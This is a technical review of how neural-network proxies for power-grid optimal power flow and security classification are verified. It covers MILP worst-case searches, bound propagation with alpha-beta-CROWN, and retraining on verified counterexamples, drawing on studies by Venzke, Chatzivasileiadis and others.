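In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) measured how far sampling can understate the worst case for OPF proxies under the DC equations. They let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum, solved 100,000 samples per grid, and used 80 percent of them for training. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. For each network, they recorded the largest breach of a limit in any of the 100,000 samples, then computed the true maximum over all permitted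 loads with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation that represents the network exactly. The figures below are in megawatts, averaged over five networks per grid. "Average" is the mean, over the test set, of the largest breach in each sample.

| Grid | Loads | Generator limits: average / largest sampled / exact worst | Line limits: average / largest sampled / exact worst |
|---|---|---|---|
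| 9-bus | 3 | 0.07 / 2.5 / 2.8 | 0.02 / 1.8 / 1.9 |
| 30-bus | 21 | 0.00 / 1.7 / 3.6 | 0.01 / 0.6 / 3.1 |
| 39-bus | 21 | 0.71 / 51.9 / 270.6 | 1.02 / 37.2 / 120.0 |
| 57-bus | 42 | 0.24 / 4.2 / 23.7 | 0.00 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 99 | 8.21 / 149.4 / 997.8 | 1.35 / 15.6 / 510.8 |
| 162-bus | 113 | 9.11 / 228.0 / 1,563.3 | 2.07 / 180.0 / 974.1 |
| 300-bus | 199 | 15.33 / 474.5 / 3,658.5 | 96.13 / 692.7 / 3,449.3 |

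The networks do well on the usual measure, with an average prediction error below 1 percent of the generators' ranges on every grid. But on the 118-bus grid, a permitted load pattern leads to a 998 MW breach of generator limits, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The largest breach found in 100,000 samples was less than a sixth of that.

According to the abstract, the exact worst case is up to one order of magnitude larger than the sampled one. That fits most of the table, where the exact value averages 6.7 times the sampled one, but the ratio reaches 32.7 for line limits on the 118-bus grid. For generators, the ratio rises from 1.1 with three loads to 7.7 with 199, as the sampling arithmetic would suggest. The number of loads can't be the only cause, since the 30-bus and 39-bus grids both have 21 loads but ratios of 2.1 and 5.2. On the 57-bus grid, the exact calculation proved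 that no permitted load pattern makes the neural network overload a line, which sampling could not have proved.

Venzke and colleagues also computed how far a predicted setting can be from the optimal one. On the 118-bus grid, the worst distance was 266 percent of a generator's range, compared with 35 percent in the samples. The worst cost error was only 1.6 percent of the cost at full load. They could not solve this harder problem for the two largest grids within three hours.

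In 18 of the 35 neural networks, the worst generator breach occurred at the slack generator, whose output the neural network does not predict. This generator has to supply any power that the other generators' predicted outputs don't cover, so many small errors in the same direction add up there. Part of the 998 MW may come from modelling a single slack generator, because several generators would share the mismatch on a real grid.

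### The edge of the training domain

The load patterns that produced the worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range. Venzke and colleagues checked this by narrowing the range from 60–100 percent to 68–92 percent, and every worst-case figure for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell below 20 percent of its original value. They recommend training a network on a wider range of loads than it will be used on.

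The improvement is likely due to the middle having training data on all sides, whereas an edge has it on only one. Denser data in the middle does not explain it. With 99 independent loads, the chance that a sample has all of them between 68 and 92 percent is about 1 in 10²², so the training data almost certainly contained no such sample.

The experiment supports the recommendation only indirectly, because Venzke and colleagues tested the same networks on a smaller range and did not retrain any on a larger one. Training on a larger range is also difficult at high loads. To have the same margin, a network for loads of 60 to 100 percent would need training data from 52 to 108 percent. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100 percent because the OPF often has no solution above it, so there would often be no correct answer to train on at the loads that stress the grid most.

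Giraud and colleagues repeated the test on AC proxies. They had also found certified violations far above the sampled ones for these proxies, though the certified values are upper bounds and some are loose. On a smaller range, nearly all violations shrank to almost nothing for the proxies that predict generator settings. Large values remained for the proxies that predict voltages, but this may only be because the bounds were still loose.

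### Are such inputs too rare to matter?

A proxy that runs every five minutes produces about 105,000 outputs a year. If it is wrong for 1 in 100,000 of the grid states it receives, it makes about one error a year, which an operator with other safeguards might accept. A classifier with the same error rate that screens 1,000 scenarios every five minutes would make about 1,000 errors a year. The errors would also come in clusters, because a grid that enters a range of states where the network is wrong will probably still be in that range five minutes later.

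However, the share of the input space is a poor guide to how often a state occurs, because real loads rise and fall together. This partly supports the objection, since an exact worst case may need some loads at their maximum and their neighbours at their minimum, a pattern a real grid might never reach. Giraud and colleagues trained on loads with a correlation of 0.75 but verified every combination in the full range, including many that such loads would hardly ever produce. Venzke and colleagues used only upper and lower limits on the loads, but their method accepts any linear condition, so an operator could exclude implausible patterns.

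But correlation also makes some extremes far more common. In the example with 99 equal loads, a total demand of 95 percent is nearly 13 standard deviations above the mean if the loads are independent, but only 1.5 if every pair has a correlation of 0.75. A state that independent sampling would almost never produce then occurs on many days of the year.

Unusual conditions weaken the objection further. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) name renewables, extreme weather and data-centre loads as growing sources of uncertainty for grid operators. Liu and colleagues took networks trained on typical 118-bus data and tested them on changed conditions. When they roughly doubled the spread of the loads, the typical method's results became about three times worse under the DC equations and twice as bad under the AC equations.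 In a heavily loaded, congested version of the grid, the plain neural network's prediction error rose from 0.7 to 78 percent (DC) and from 0.3 to 87 percent (AC). That version also has different operating limits, which the network doesn't receive as inputs, so it could not have got everything right. Neither test simulates a storm, but both show that a low error in typical conditions is weak evidence of accuracy under heavy load, when a wrong answer is likely to do the most harm.

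Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed set of lines, so neither the test score nor the exact worst case covers outages. A proxy that receives only the loads gives the same answer before and after a line fails, although the correct answer may have changed. For this reason, *PFΔ* includes grids with one or two components missing. It also includes cases close to the point where the power flow has no solution.

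The rarity of these failures does not protect against an attacker who searches for them. Venzke and colleagues' calculations took an average of about five minutes per neural network on a laptop and found the load patterns that cause the largest breaches, which 100,000 samples had missed. An outsider would still need access to the neural network and a way past the operator's data checks, but the operator already has the network and can run the same search before using it.

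## How is a counterexample found and verified?

The owner of a network knows every weight, so they can search for errors using the network's equations instead of random inputs. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis write a trained classifier as linear conditions and use an optimisation program to search near a known sample for an input that the classifier labels differently. They then run the conventional grid calculation on that input to check whether the new label is wrong.

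A grid with one input is enough to follow the method. Suppose its loading x runs from 0 to 1 and the grid is safe up to x = 0.70. The network gives "safe" a constant score y₁ = 0.33 and gives "unsafe" the score y₂ = max(0, x − 0.4). The label depends on the margin between the two:

y₁ − y₂ = 0.33 − max(0, x − 0.4).

The margin is positive up to x = 0.73, so the network labels the grid safe up to that point. Every loading between 0.70 and 0.73 is therefore a false "safe". In a network with dozens of inputs, nobody can find such errors by inspecting the formula.

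### A neuron as four inequalities

Optimisation programs can solve very large problems quickly if all the relations are linear. The max in a ReLU is not linear, but it has two linear pieces. The neuron is either on, and passes its input ẑ through, or off, and outputs zero. A yes/no variable r says which (1 for on, 0 for off). If ẑ always lies between a negative lower limit ℓ and a positive upper limit u, four inequalities fix the output z:

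z ≥ 0
z ≥ ẑ
z ≤ u·r
z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − r).

With r = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ ẑ, which together with the second gives z = ẑ. With r = 0, the third forces z to zero, and the second then allows only inputs with ẑ ≤ 0. This encoding is exact. In the example, ẑ = x − 0.4 lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so ℓ = −0.4 and u = 0.6.

Doing this for every neuron turns the whole network into a MILP with one yes/no variable per neuron. The 9-bus and 14-bus classifiers each have three layers of 50 neurons, so each MILP has 150 of these variables and up to 2¹⁵⁰ on/off patterns. The solver does not have to try them all, as explained below.

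### The search around one sample

For a sample x₀ that the network labels safe, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis solve

minimise y₁ − y₂ over x, with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

For a sample labelled unsafe, the solver minimises y₂ − y₁ instead. If the minimum is positive, the network gives every input in the box around x₀ the same label. This holds only if the solver has finished and proved that no lower value exists. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns an input that the network labels differently, and the grid calculation must then check whether that label is right.

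For example, the network correctly labels the sample x₀ = 0.74 unsafe. With an ε of 0.03, the search covers 0.71 to 0.77. The difference y₂ − y₁ is smallest at 0.71, where it is 0.31 − 0.33 = −0.02, so the network labels the grid safe there. But the grid calculation shows that it is unsafe, so 0.71 is a verified counterexample. A developer can add it to the training data with the label "unsafe".

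With ε raised to 0.05, the search covers 0.69 to 0.79 and returns 0.69, because the difference is even lower there (−0.04). The grid is safe at 0.69, so the change of label is correct and the sample is recorded as having no adversarial example. The error at 0.71 is still inside the box, but the search returns only the input where the new label leads by the largest margin, and nobody checks the others. Counts made this way are lower bounds, and they can miss more as ε grows. This applies to the adversarial examples that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis counted on the 162-bus DC grid at an ε of 10 percent. They also ran smaller values of ε, which helps if an error found at a small ε still counts at the larger ones.

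Finally, take x₀ = 0.68, which the network correctly labels safe, with an ε of 0.04. The margin is smallest at the top of the range, x = 0.72, where it is 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.01. This is still positive, so the label provably never changes between 0.64 and 0.72. But the label should change at 0.70, so the network is wrong on a quarter of the range even though the proof is sound. To conclude that a constant label is correct, the engineer must know from some other source that the grid is safe throughout the box. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis assume this when they describe the guarantee an operator would get.

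Widening the box around 0.68 doesn't help either. With an ε of 0.06, the search returns 0.74, where "unsafe" is the right answer. The developer has to start from unsafe samples to find a false "safe" of this kind, and from safe samples to find a false "unsafe". A false "safe" is the dangerous error, so a developer with little computing time should probably use it on unsafe samples close to the boundary.

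### What the grid calculation decides

The check takes only one conventional calculation per input found. Researchers who work on images have no such calculation, so Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, had to sort counterexamples by eye. For one network that reads handwritten digits, their counts imply that 79 of 695 counterexamples (11 percent, though they give 12.86 percent) were not real errors, because the altered digit had come to resemble the new label. On a grid, the share of correct label changes depends on ε and can be large. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found that on the 9-bus grid, many of the changes above an ε of 1 percent were correct, because the altered input had crossed the real security boundary. Without the grid calculation, these inputs would have gone into the training data with the wrong label.

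### The nearest label change and the largest violation

The same encoding answers other questions if the objective changes. One variant drops the fixed ε and looks for the closest input with a different label. For a sample labelled safe this is

minimise ε over x and ε, with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i and y₂ ≥ y₁.

The result is the largest box around the sample in which the label cannot change. An operator could read it as "the network labels every state as safe when generator 1 produces 50 to 100 MW and generator 2 produces 30 to 80 MW". In the one-neuron example, the label change nearest to 0.74 is at 0.73, a distance of 0.01. Just below 0.73, the network labels an unsafe grid as safe, so this variant finds the error that the search with an ε of 0.05 missed.

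For an OPF proxy the natural question is how badly its output can break a limit. Venzke and colleagues define the violation for each generator as

v = max(p̂ − p_max, p_min − p̂, 0),

where p̂ is the predicted output and p_max and p_min are the generator's limits. They maximise the largest v over all permitted loads. There is no sample and no ε, and the max operators become further yes/no variables. Line limits work the same way, because under the DC equations the flow on each line is a fixed linear function of generation and load. No separate check has to follow, since the grid's limits are already part of the problem. The answer is still only as good as the DC approximation, so a careful engineer would also run an AC power flow on the worst load pattern.

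Finding the largest distance between the proxy's answer and the optimal one is harder, because the optimum changes with the loads. A DC-OPF is a linear program, so a solution is optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of equations and inequalities called the optimality conditions. Venzke and colleagues added these conditions to the MILP, so that it includes the optimal answer for every load pattern the solver considers. Each generator and line limit then adds yes/no variables and a constant M, which must be large enough not to cut off any solution but small enough not to cause rounding problems. They set every M to 100,000 and checked afterwards that none had affected the solution. Solving for both the largest distance and the largest excess cost took an average of 0.3 minutes on the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid.

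The same method could be applied to a security classifier under the DC equations, because the line flows after each outage are also linear in the inputs. The search would maximise the breach of a limit among all inputs that the network labels safe. In the one-neuron example, it would find 0.73 regardless of which samples the developer had.

### Making the search fast enough

The solver begins by letting every r take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. The minimum of this relaxed problem can't be higher than the true minimum, because the relaxed problem allows every solution the real network allows, plus others. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and repeats the calculation for each. This method, called branch and bound, discards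 a whole branch of on/off patterns as soon as its relaxed minimum is positive.

The limits ℓ and u determine how well this works. In the search around 0.68, with ℓ = −0.4 and u = 0.6, the relaxed inequalities allow z to reach 0.432 at x = 0.72, instead of the true 0.32. The lowest margin is then −0.102, which is inconclusive, so the solver has to branch on r. Setting r = 0 would require x to be 0.4 or less, which is outside the box, and setting r = 1 gives a margin of at least 0.01, so these two cases complete the proof. But inside the box, x − 0.4 always lies between 0.24 and 0.32. If ℓ and u are set to those values, the neuron is always on, r disappears, and the first calculation gives a lowest margin of 0.01 without branching.

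Interval arithmetic tightens the limits with the least computation. To find the highest value that can enter a neuron, it multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of the signal it carries and each negative weight by the lowest, then adds the bias. It repeats this for each layer. In Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's tests on the 9-bus network with all its weights, it cut the time for one calculation from 6.5 to 3.7 seconds but raised another from 473 to 818 seconds. In their test on the 162-bus grid, it raised the time from 22 to 30 seconds. The results may be mixed because small changes to a MILP can change how the solver searches for a solution.

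After interval arithmetic, Venzke and colleagues tightened the bounds on each neuron's value by minimising and maximising it, first with the relaxed problem and then with the full MILP. This took 3.4 minutes on average, compared with 1.4 minutes for the worst-case searches.

They also took a shortcut that weakens their proofs somewhat. If a neuron was always on, or always off, for every sample in the dataset, they fixed it in that state, which removed 56.5 percent of the yes/no variables. A neuron that stayed off for 100,000 samples may still switch on in a part of the input space that no sample reached, and the largest violations are found at the edges of that space. The violations they report are real, because an actual load pattern produces each one. But their claim that no larger violation exists is strictly proven only if the fixed neurons never switch anywhere in the permitted range,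 and they don't describe checking this.

Sparse weights reduced solving time the most. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set the smallest weights to zero during retraining, a few at a time, until 80 percent of them were zero. On the 9-bus grid, the average time to find the nearest label change fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. On the 162-bus grid, whose network has four layers of 100 neurons, the solver found no solution for the full network within 50 minutes but took about 22 seconds for the sparse one. They attribute the speedup to fewer yes/no variables. Sparse layers also tend to give tighter limits on each neuron, since each neuron sums fewer inputs.

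On the 9-bus grid, making the network sparse lowered test accuracy from 98.3 to 97.8 percent and raised the number of false "safe" labels from 11 to 15 among 1,174 unsafe test points. Any guarantee applies only to the sparse network, so an operator who verifies that version also has to use it.

### Keeping out inputs that the grid cannot produce

Without the physics as a condition, a search may return a state that no grid could be in, as the wind example at the start showed. For the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore required the slack generator to stay within its own limits:

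P_min ≤ total load − output of all other generators ≤ P_max.

This is linear, so it fits into the MILP without trouble.

On the 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked how far generator outputs must rise from zero before the network labels any state safe. The answer was 59.4 percent of each input's range without the power balance constraint and 65.2 percent with it. They call the 65.2 percent figure reasonably close to the true one, since the DC calculation shows that no truly safe state lies closer than 66.2 percent. Below 65.2 percent, the network therefore correctly labels every possible state unsafe. The state that the search returned at 65.2 percent is a false "safe", but only by a small distance.

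Such conditions limit both the search and the guarantee to inputs that satisfy them, so the operator needs a check that rejects all other inputs before they reach the network. The AC power-flow equations contain products and cosines, which a MILP can only approximate. Parker kept the equations exact when searching a power-flow surrogate, but used a solver that finds only local solutions.

### Bound propagation and branching

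A different family of methods gives up the exact minimum and asks only whether it is positive. Bound propagation passes guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is its simplest form, and a network with two neurons shows its weakness. Suppose the output is

d = max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, x − 0.5),

and x lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The first neuron's value is between 0 and 0.4, the second's between 0 and 0.3, so interval arithmetic puts d between −0.3 and 0.4. The truth is 0 to 0.1. Interval arithmetic has combined the first neuron at x = 0.8 with the second at x = 0.4, although both receive the same x.

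CROWN, a method from machine-learning research, avoids this by carrying straight lines in x through the network instead of plain numbers. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with one line that is never above it and one that is never below it. For the line below the second neuron, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid:

max(0, x − 0.5) ≥ α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the ceiling on d is still 0.4. With α = 1, the two x terms cancel and the ceiling is 0.1, the true maximum of d. A refinement called alpha-CROWN adjusts these slopes step by step, much as training adjusts weights, to make the bound as tight as it can.

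In larger networks, the bounds stay somewhat loose whatever slopes are chosen. Beta-CROWN tightens them by branching, which means splitting an uncertain neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounding each again, with extra multipliers (the β) that enforce the split. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes how the combined method, alpha-beta-CROWN, can also split the input region into smaller boxes where the lines fit more closely. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this task because they can bound tens of thousands of sub-regions at once. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of 99 loads once would produce 2⁹⁹ boxes, so splitting neurons is more promising for most grid networks.

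According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), a query to alpha-beta-CROWN returns true, false or unknown within its time limit. Each query tests only one threshold, so Giraud and colleagues search for the worst violation by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Suppose they know that a violation can't exceed 8 MW. They ask whether it always stays below 4 MW, and the verifier proves that it does, so the upper bound drops to 4. They ask about 2 MW, and the verifier returns a load pattern with a violation of 2.6 MW, which becomes the lower bound. They ask about 3.3 MW, and the verifier runs out of time. The procedure then raises the lower bound to 3.3 without proof, leaves the upper bound at 4 and continues. If every later query also times out, it reports 4 MW. That is a valid certified bound, but the largest violation found is 2.6 MW, and the true maximum could be anywhere between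 the two.

The certified bound can be far larger than any violation found by sampling. For one of Giraud and colleagues' networks on a 793-bus grid, trained in the ordinary way, the certified bound on voltage violations was 53 pu, about fifty times the nominal voltage, while the largest violation in 5,000 test samples was 0.01 pu. The 53 pu bound mostly reflects how loose the bounds were when time ran out. Giraud and colleagues also use CROWN bounds during training, separately from verification.

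### What each method proves

| Method | When it succeeds | When it stops without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| MILP | The exact smallest margin or largest violation, and the input that produces it | A proven limit on one side and, if the solver has found any valid input, a real case on the other |
| Bound propagation alone | A proof that the property holds | Nothing; the network may or may not break the property |
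| Bound propagation with branching | A proof, or an input that breaks the property | "Unknown"; in a search for the worst violation, a ceiling that may be far too high |
| Local search | An input that breaks the property | Nothing |

The first and third methods are complete, which means that with enough time they always determine whether a counterexample exists. This matters for a safety-critical system, but the time required may be too long to be practical.

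Local search follows the slope of the objective from a starting point until it can't improve any further. Afzal and colleagues note that the well-known attacks of this kind on image classifiers can't show that no adversarial example exists. If the aim is only to collect errors for retraining, though, an input found by local search is as useful as one from a MILP, provided the grid calculation confirms the error.

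### How large a network can be

Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis applied alpha-beta-CROWN to grid problems in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023). They trained an OPF proxy with ten layers and 1,000 ReLUs for a 300-bus grid under the DC equations, and asked whether any loads within 25 percent of nominal could push any of 68 generators over its limit.

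Verifiers expect a single output to test, and running 68 separate proofs would be slow. The three used the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b),

which is itself a ReLU calculation. If a and b are the distances of two generators from their limits, the smaller distance belongs to the generator closer to trouble. They added layers to the trained network that compare the distances in pairs, then the winners in pairs, and so on until one number remains. If that number can't be negative, no generator can exceed its limit.

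They repeated the test with all limits scaled to between 80 and 120 percent of their real values. At 110 percent and below, alpha-beta-CROWN found a violation in about six seconds, compared with 35 to 43 seconds for the MILP solver Gurobi. At 120 percent, alpha-beta-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. So the proxy can set a generator's output more than 10 percent above its limit, but provably never more than 20 percent above it.

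The factor of 200 between the two solvers comes from that one case. Alpha-beta-CROWN ran on a powerful GPU and Gurobi on an ordinary processor. Gurobi also received the network directly, with no mention of tighter neuron limits or sparse weights. Those techniques had let Venzke and colleagues solve a 300-bus case within minutes, though for a network of 150 neurons. A MILP prepared this way might have narrowed the gap. Still, finding an existing violation is easier than proving that none exists, and the GPU's advantage was by far the largest on the proof.

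Alpha-beta-CROWN accepted only a box of inputs, so it could not enforce physical equations such as the power balance at each bus. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis found a way to move linear conditions into the objective, where a multiplier penalises any breach. They tested this on a 4-bus grid with a network of four neurons. The property was true in all six versions of the test, but the bound was tight enough to prove it in only two. They had not yet added branching, which should resolve the other four. A box is often good enough for an OPF proxy whose only inputs are the loads, but usually not for a classifier that takes generator outputs.

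The AC equations are harder still because they multiply voltages by currents, even when the network itself is simple. Earlier exact searches on AC proxies took up to five hours for small grids. Giraud and colleagues used GenBaB, a later extension of alpha-beta-CROWN that can also split these products at well-chosen points. With a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds, they obtained certified bounds for proxies with three hidden layers of up to 250 neurons, on grids of 57 to 793 buses.

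How much the verifier could certify depended on the design of the proxy. It covered generator outputs, voltages and line flows for proxies that predict the voltage at every bus, but only the generator settings for proxies that predict those settings. In the second case, a power flow calculation then finds the remaining values by repeated correction, so there is no fixed formula through which to pass a bound. A certificate for such a proxy therefore does not cover line overloads and low voltages, the problems that operators worry about most.

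*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) still pursues exact methods, for larger grids. But a 793-bus grid is small compared with the 70,000-bus case in the solver benchmark by Donnot and colleagues. The voltage neural network for the 793-bus grid has about 0.8 million weights before pruning, roughly a tenth of the parameters in the surrogate that Parker searched.

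Memory is one obstacle to scaling verification further. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard bound-propagation programs keep all the weights and bounding-line coefficients on a single GPU. They spread both over several GPUs with techniques used to train large models. Their work isn't specific to power systems, but it is probably more useful for grids than for most applications, because every voltage and line limit under test adds more coefficients.

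## How far does retraining improve a network that labels grid states safe or unsafe?

When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained their 9-bus classifier on 1,152 verified counterexamples, its errors on held-out test data fell by more than three quarters. This is direct evidence that retraining on counterexamples can improve a security classifier. But it comes from one small grid, and choosing extra training points in a way that takes less computation might have reduced errors as much.

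### The procedure

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis start from a trained network, search around every training sample for label changes over a range of ε values, and check each change with the grid calculation. They add the confirmed errors to the training data with the correct labels and leave out the inputs that really crossed a grid limit. They then retrain the network on the enlarged dataset with the same cross-entropy loss.

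Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis search for errors around the test samples only to measure the network before and after retraining. Adding those errors to the training data would teach the network the right answers where it will be tested, so its score would rise even if it had improved nowhere else.

The computing time is modest on a small grid. Finding the nearest label change in the sparse 9-bus network takes 0.3 seconds on average, so a pass over 8,500 training samples takes about 43 minutes on a laptop for each value of ε.

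### Why a counterexample moves the boundary

The one-input grid from earlier is safe up to a loading of 0.70, but the network labels it safe up to 0.73. Suppose the nearest training samples are a safe one at 0.68 and an unsafe one at 0.74. Any boundary between those two fits the data perfectly, so training does little to favor 0.70 over 0.73. Once the counterexample at 0.71 is added to the data with the label "unsafe", only a boundary between 0.68 and 0.71 fits.

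A random new sample would have a 6 percent chance of falling between 0.68 and 0.74, the only interval where it would narrow the range of possible boundaries, and a 3 percent chance of landing on an actual error. The 9-bus classifier mislabels 2.2 percent of its test samples, so 1,152 random points would include about 25 errors, whereas all 1,152 counterexamples are errors.

The loss function adds to this effect. If s is the score of the wrong label minus the score of the right one, the cross-entropy loss on a sample and its slope are

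L = ln(1 + eˢ), dL/ds = eˢ / (1 + eˢ).

The slope determines how strongly the sample affects the weights, and it equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Multiplying both scores of the one-input network by 100 gives realistic probabilities without changing any labels. The counterexample at 0.71 then has s = 2 and a slope of 0.88. An unsafe sample at 0.90, far from the boundary, has s = −17 and a slope of 0.00000004. The network already labels that sample correctly with near certainty, so the sample has almost no effect on further training.

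The unsafe sample at 0.74 has a pull of 0.27, although the network labels it correctly. Samples close to the boundary are therefore useful even when they aren't errors, so some of the benefit of counterexamples in the experiment may come simply from their being near the boundary.

The procedure could also add correct label changes to the training data. With an ε of 0.05, the search around 0.74 returns 0.69, where the label change is correct. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis would leave this input out, but the grid calculation has already labelled it, so adding it would need no further check. With 0.69 labelled safe and 0.71 labelled unsafe, the boundary has to lie between them, so retraining can't move it far into the safe region.

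In a grid with four inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a three-dimensional surface, and a single counterexample corrects only the part around it. The network also uses the same weights for every state, so correcting the boundary in one place can disturb it in another. Retraining therefore needs many counterexamples, and only a fresh test can show whether the network has improved overall.

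### The 9-bus experiment

The 9-bus grid has three generators, a wind farm that produces up to 300 MW, and one load that varies between 0 and 200 MW. A state is safe if it is N-1 secure under the DC equations for the outage of any one of six lines. The classifier's four inputs are the outputs of two generators, the output of the wind farm, and the variable load. The third generator supplies the remaining demand.

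Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis drew 10,000 states by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly over the range of each input. They used 8,500 for training and 1,500 for testing. The sparse network, which has three layers of 50 neurons, was retrained once, after they added the 1,152 counterexamples to the training set. The sample counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

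| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Test samples labelled wrongly | 33 | 7 or 8 |
| Test samples with an adversarial example, small ε | 1.3% (about 20) | 0.7% (about 10) |
| Test samples with an adversarial example, ε of 10% | 2.9% (about 44) | 0.9% (about 14) |

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis give ε as "1%" for both pairs of adversarial figures. The second "1%" must be a misprint for 10 percent, because earlier in the same passage they give 2.9 percent as the original network's share at an ε of 10 percent.

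The gain in accuracy is the most reliable of these results because it doesn't depend on the search. The original network made 15 dangerous errors on the test set, labelling unsafe samples safe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis don't report how many of the retrained network's errors were of this kind, but it made at most eight errors in total. Even if all eight were dangerous, the number of dangerous errors would have fallen by almost half.

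The improvement at small ε is less certain. With about 10 cases among 1,500 samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 percent, and the upper end matches the share before retraining. On the other hand, the retrained network labels about 25 more test samples correctly. Many of these probably lie close to the boundary, where they could easily have had adversarial examples and raised the count.

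At an ε of 10 percent, the fall is too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret because the search returns only one input per sample. Suppose retraining moved the boundary of the one-input network from 0.73 to 0.71. With evenly spread samples, the share for which the search returns an error would fall from 3 to 1 percent, but unsafe samples with a false "safe" within reach would still make up a tenth of all samples. The fall from 2.9 to 0.9 percent is therefore better evidence that the mislabelled region shrank than that fewer samples lie near it. The size of the region should also matter more to an operator.

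The number of added examples, 1,152, is also surprisingly high. If 2.9 percent of the 8,500 training samples had an adversarial example at an ε of 10 percent, as in the test set, one pass would have found about 250. The most likely reason for the difference is that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis pooled the results for several values of ε. Many of the added points would then come from the same training samples and lie close together, so they would cover less of the boundary than 1,152 points from different samples would.

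### Why adversarial accuracy hardly changed

Adversarial accuracy, which treats every label change within ε as an error, was similar before and after retraining for every ε above 1 percent. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis attribute this to label changes that are correct because the altered input has crossed the real security boundary.

The one-input grid shows why the measure improves at a small ε and then stops responding. The table assumes evenly spread samples.

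| | Boundary at 0.73 | Perfect boundary at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy, ε of 1% | 96% | 98% |
| Adversarial accuracy, ε of 10% | 80% | 80% |

At an ε of 10 percent, each network fails on every sample within 0.10 of its own boundary. That is a fifth of the samples for both, so the position of the boundary no longer affects the total. In this example, the measure differs between the two networks only when ε is smaller than 0.03, the distance between the learned boundary and the true one.

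A developer who judged retraining by adversarial accuracy at a large ε might therefore conclude that it had achieved nothing. Pushing adversarial accuracy towards 100 percent would be worse, because the network would have to keep its label even where the correct label changes. The share of samples with a confirmed error is a better measure for grids, although it requires a grid calculation for every label change.

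### What else could explain the gain

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did not train a comparison network on 1,152 extra points chosen another way, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of verified counterexamples. The simplest alternative explanation is that the retrained network had 13.6 percent more training data.

The larger size of the training set probably explains only a small part of the improvement. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) found that roughly quadrupling the number of ordinary training samples reduced the overall error of a similar kind of network by 60 to 70 percent. At that rate, 13.6 percent more data would reduce the error by about a tenth, whereas the 9-bus classifier's error fell by more than 75 percent. The comparison is only a rough guide because the two tasks differ.

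Extra training time is a more plausible explanation for the improvement. Before retraining, the sparse 9-bus network mislabelled 2.7 percent of its training samples, or about 230. Afterwards it reached a test accuracy of 99.5 percent, higher than the 98.3 percent of the original network with all its weights. If the retrained network had the same number of nonzero weights, the first training run had not reached the best accuracy possible with that many weights. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis don't say how long the second run lasted or whether it started from the existing weights. A second run on only the original 8,500 samples would have shown how much of the improvement came from further training.

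The remaining explanation is location. Counterexamples lie near the boundary, and other methods can find points there without proving anything about the network.

### Other ways to find points near the boundary

Stiasny and colleagues compared several of these methods on a model of a planned offshore wind hub in the North Sea. Their network predicts the lowest damping ratio that would result from the loss of any one turbine. The damping ratio measures how quickly oscillations die away after a small disturbance, and the operator wants the lowest value to be at least 3 percent. Like the 9-bus classifier, the network has four inputs (two power settings and two control settings).

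Each of three methods added up to about 200 samples to an initial set of 625. A directed walk changes an existing sample's inputs step by step, using the slope of the true damping ratio, until the ratio is close to the 3 percent threshold. Network-informed sampling feeds a million random inputs to the half-trained network, keeps those with a predicted ratio near 3 percent, and calculates the true ratio for 200 of them. Verification-informed sampling uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to find boxes, starting from the corners of the input space, in which the prediction provably stays on one side of the threshold, and then draws 200 random points from outside those boxes.

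The table shows the mean squared error on test points with a true ratio between 2.75 and 3.25 percent, averaged over 100 training runs. The last column is for a larger dataset with no targeted points.

| How the first samples were chosen | 625 samples | With directed walks | With network-informed points | With verification-informed points | 1,296 ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 2.63 | 0.68 | 1.28 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
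| Latin hypercube | 2.27 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.29 |
| Uniform random | 1.94 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.56 | 1.63 |

Well-placed points helped far more than ordinary ones. With evenly spaced or uniform random samples, about 200 points from directed walks reduced the error near the threshold more than about 670 ordinary samples did. Verification-informed points did worst of the three types in every comparison. With Latin hypercube samples, they appear to have given no benefit on average because three of the 100 runs failed badly, with errors of nearly 20. Without those three, the average would be about 1.8, a modest improvement on 2.27.

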